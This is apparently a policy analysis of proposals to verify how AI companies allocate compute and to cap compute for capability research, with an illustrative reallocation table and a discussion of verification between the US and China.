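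Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes between two tasks for an auditor, checking that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and making sure there are no chips it cannot see. Most technical proposals address only the visible chips. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator could later prove that its declared work matched the traffic. It does not cover undeclared data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out small secret sites.

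In the late 1980s, the IAEA's nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to combine inspections with wider information about each country. For AI, inspectors could compare chip sales with declared stocks, but smuggled and domestically made chips would be harder to count.

False alarms are another problem between rivals. If a monthly check wrongly flagged one in a hundred honest data centres, it would raise about two false alarms a month across 200 honest sites. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure for establishing whether an alarm was caused by error or cheating.

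According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the amount of compute and its allocation can be verified now or in the near future. The evidence is stronger for the amount. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Methods for proving what the chips did are less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that several methods for verifying training still need research, and finds no prototype of a method that would require several parties to approve a training run.

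### Moving compute from research to customers

Dean and Larsen want companies to use the accounts to limit capability research. The freed compute would go mainly to customers, with some going to safety research and to safeguards. They illustrate this with an example company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that adds little capability, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
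| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the remainder is customer use that also feeds into training.

The company would have 2.7 times as much compute for customers without buying more chips. That would offset about 11 months of a worsening shortage at Epoch AI's growth rates for supply and demand. This gain would come only once, and the proposal doesn't reserve any of it for foreign customers, so American customers could take all of it under a home-first rule. More answers would also create more opportunities for distillation, although in the example the compute for safeguards grows about as fast as the compute for customers.

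In the post announcing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent disaster and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

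The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives a reason to question taking so much compute from research, because slower research makes customers wait longer for better models. If those models are valuable enough, customers lose less when the company takes compute for safety work from their current service instead. In one version of the model, doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within a percentage point of the result under the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Still, giving customers more compute today could leave them worse off later, especially if they need the newest models.

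Other ways of slowing research would do less for a shortage than a cap on research compute. For example, developers could agree to use only older models in their research, but this would not directly free chips for customers, as a cap would. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as such a delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

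Whether the cap would calm an international race depends on who accepts it. If only American companies slowed down, their lead over Chinese companies would shrink, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. If Chinese companies accepted the same cap, each side would need to trust the other's accounts, including its count of chips. Both would have to open some of their most closely guarded records to auditors the other side trusted, and neither government has agreed to that.
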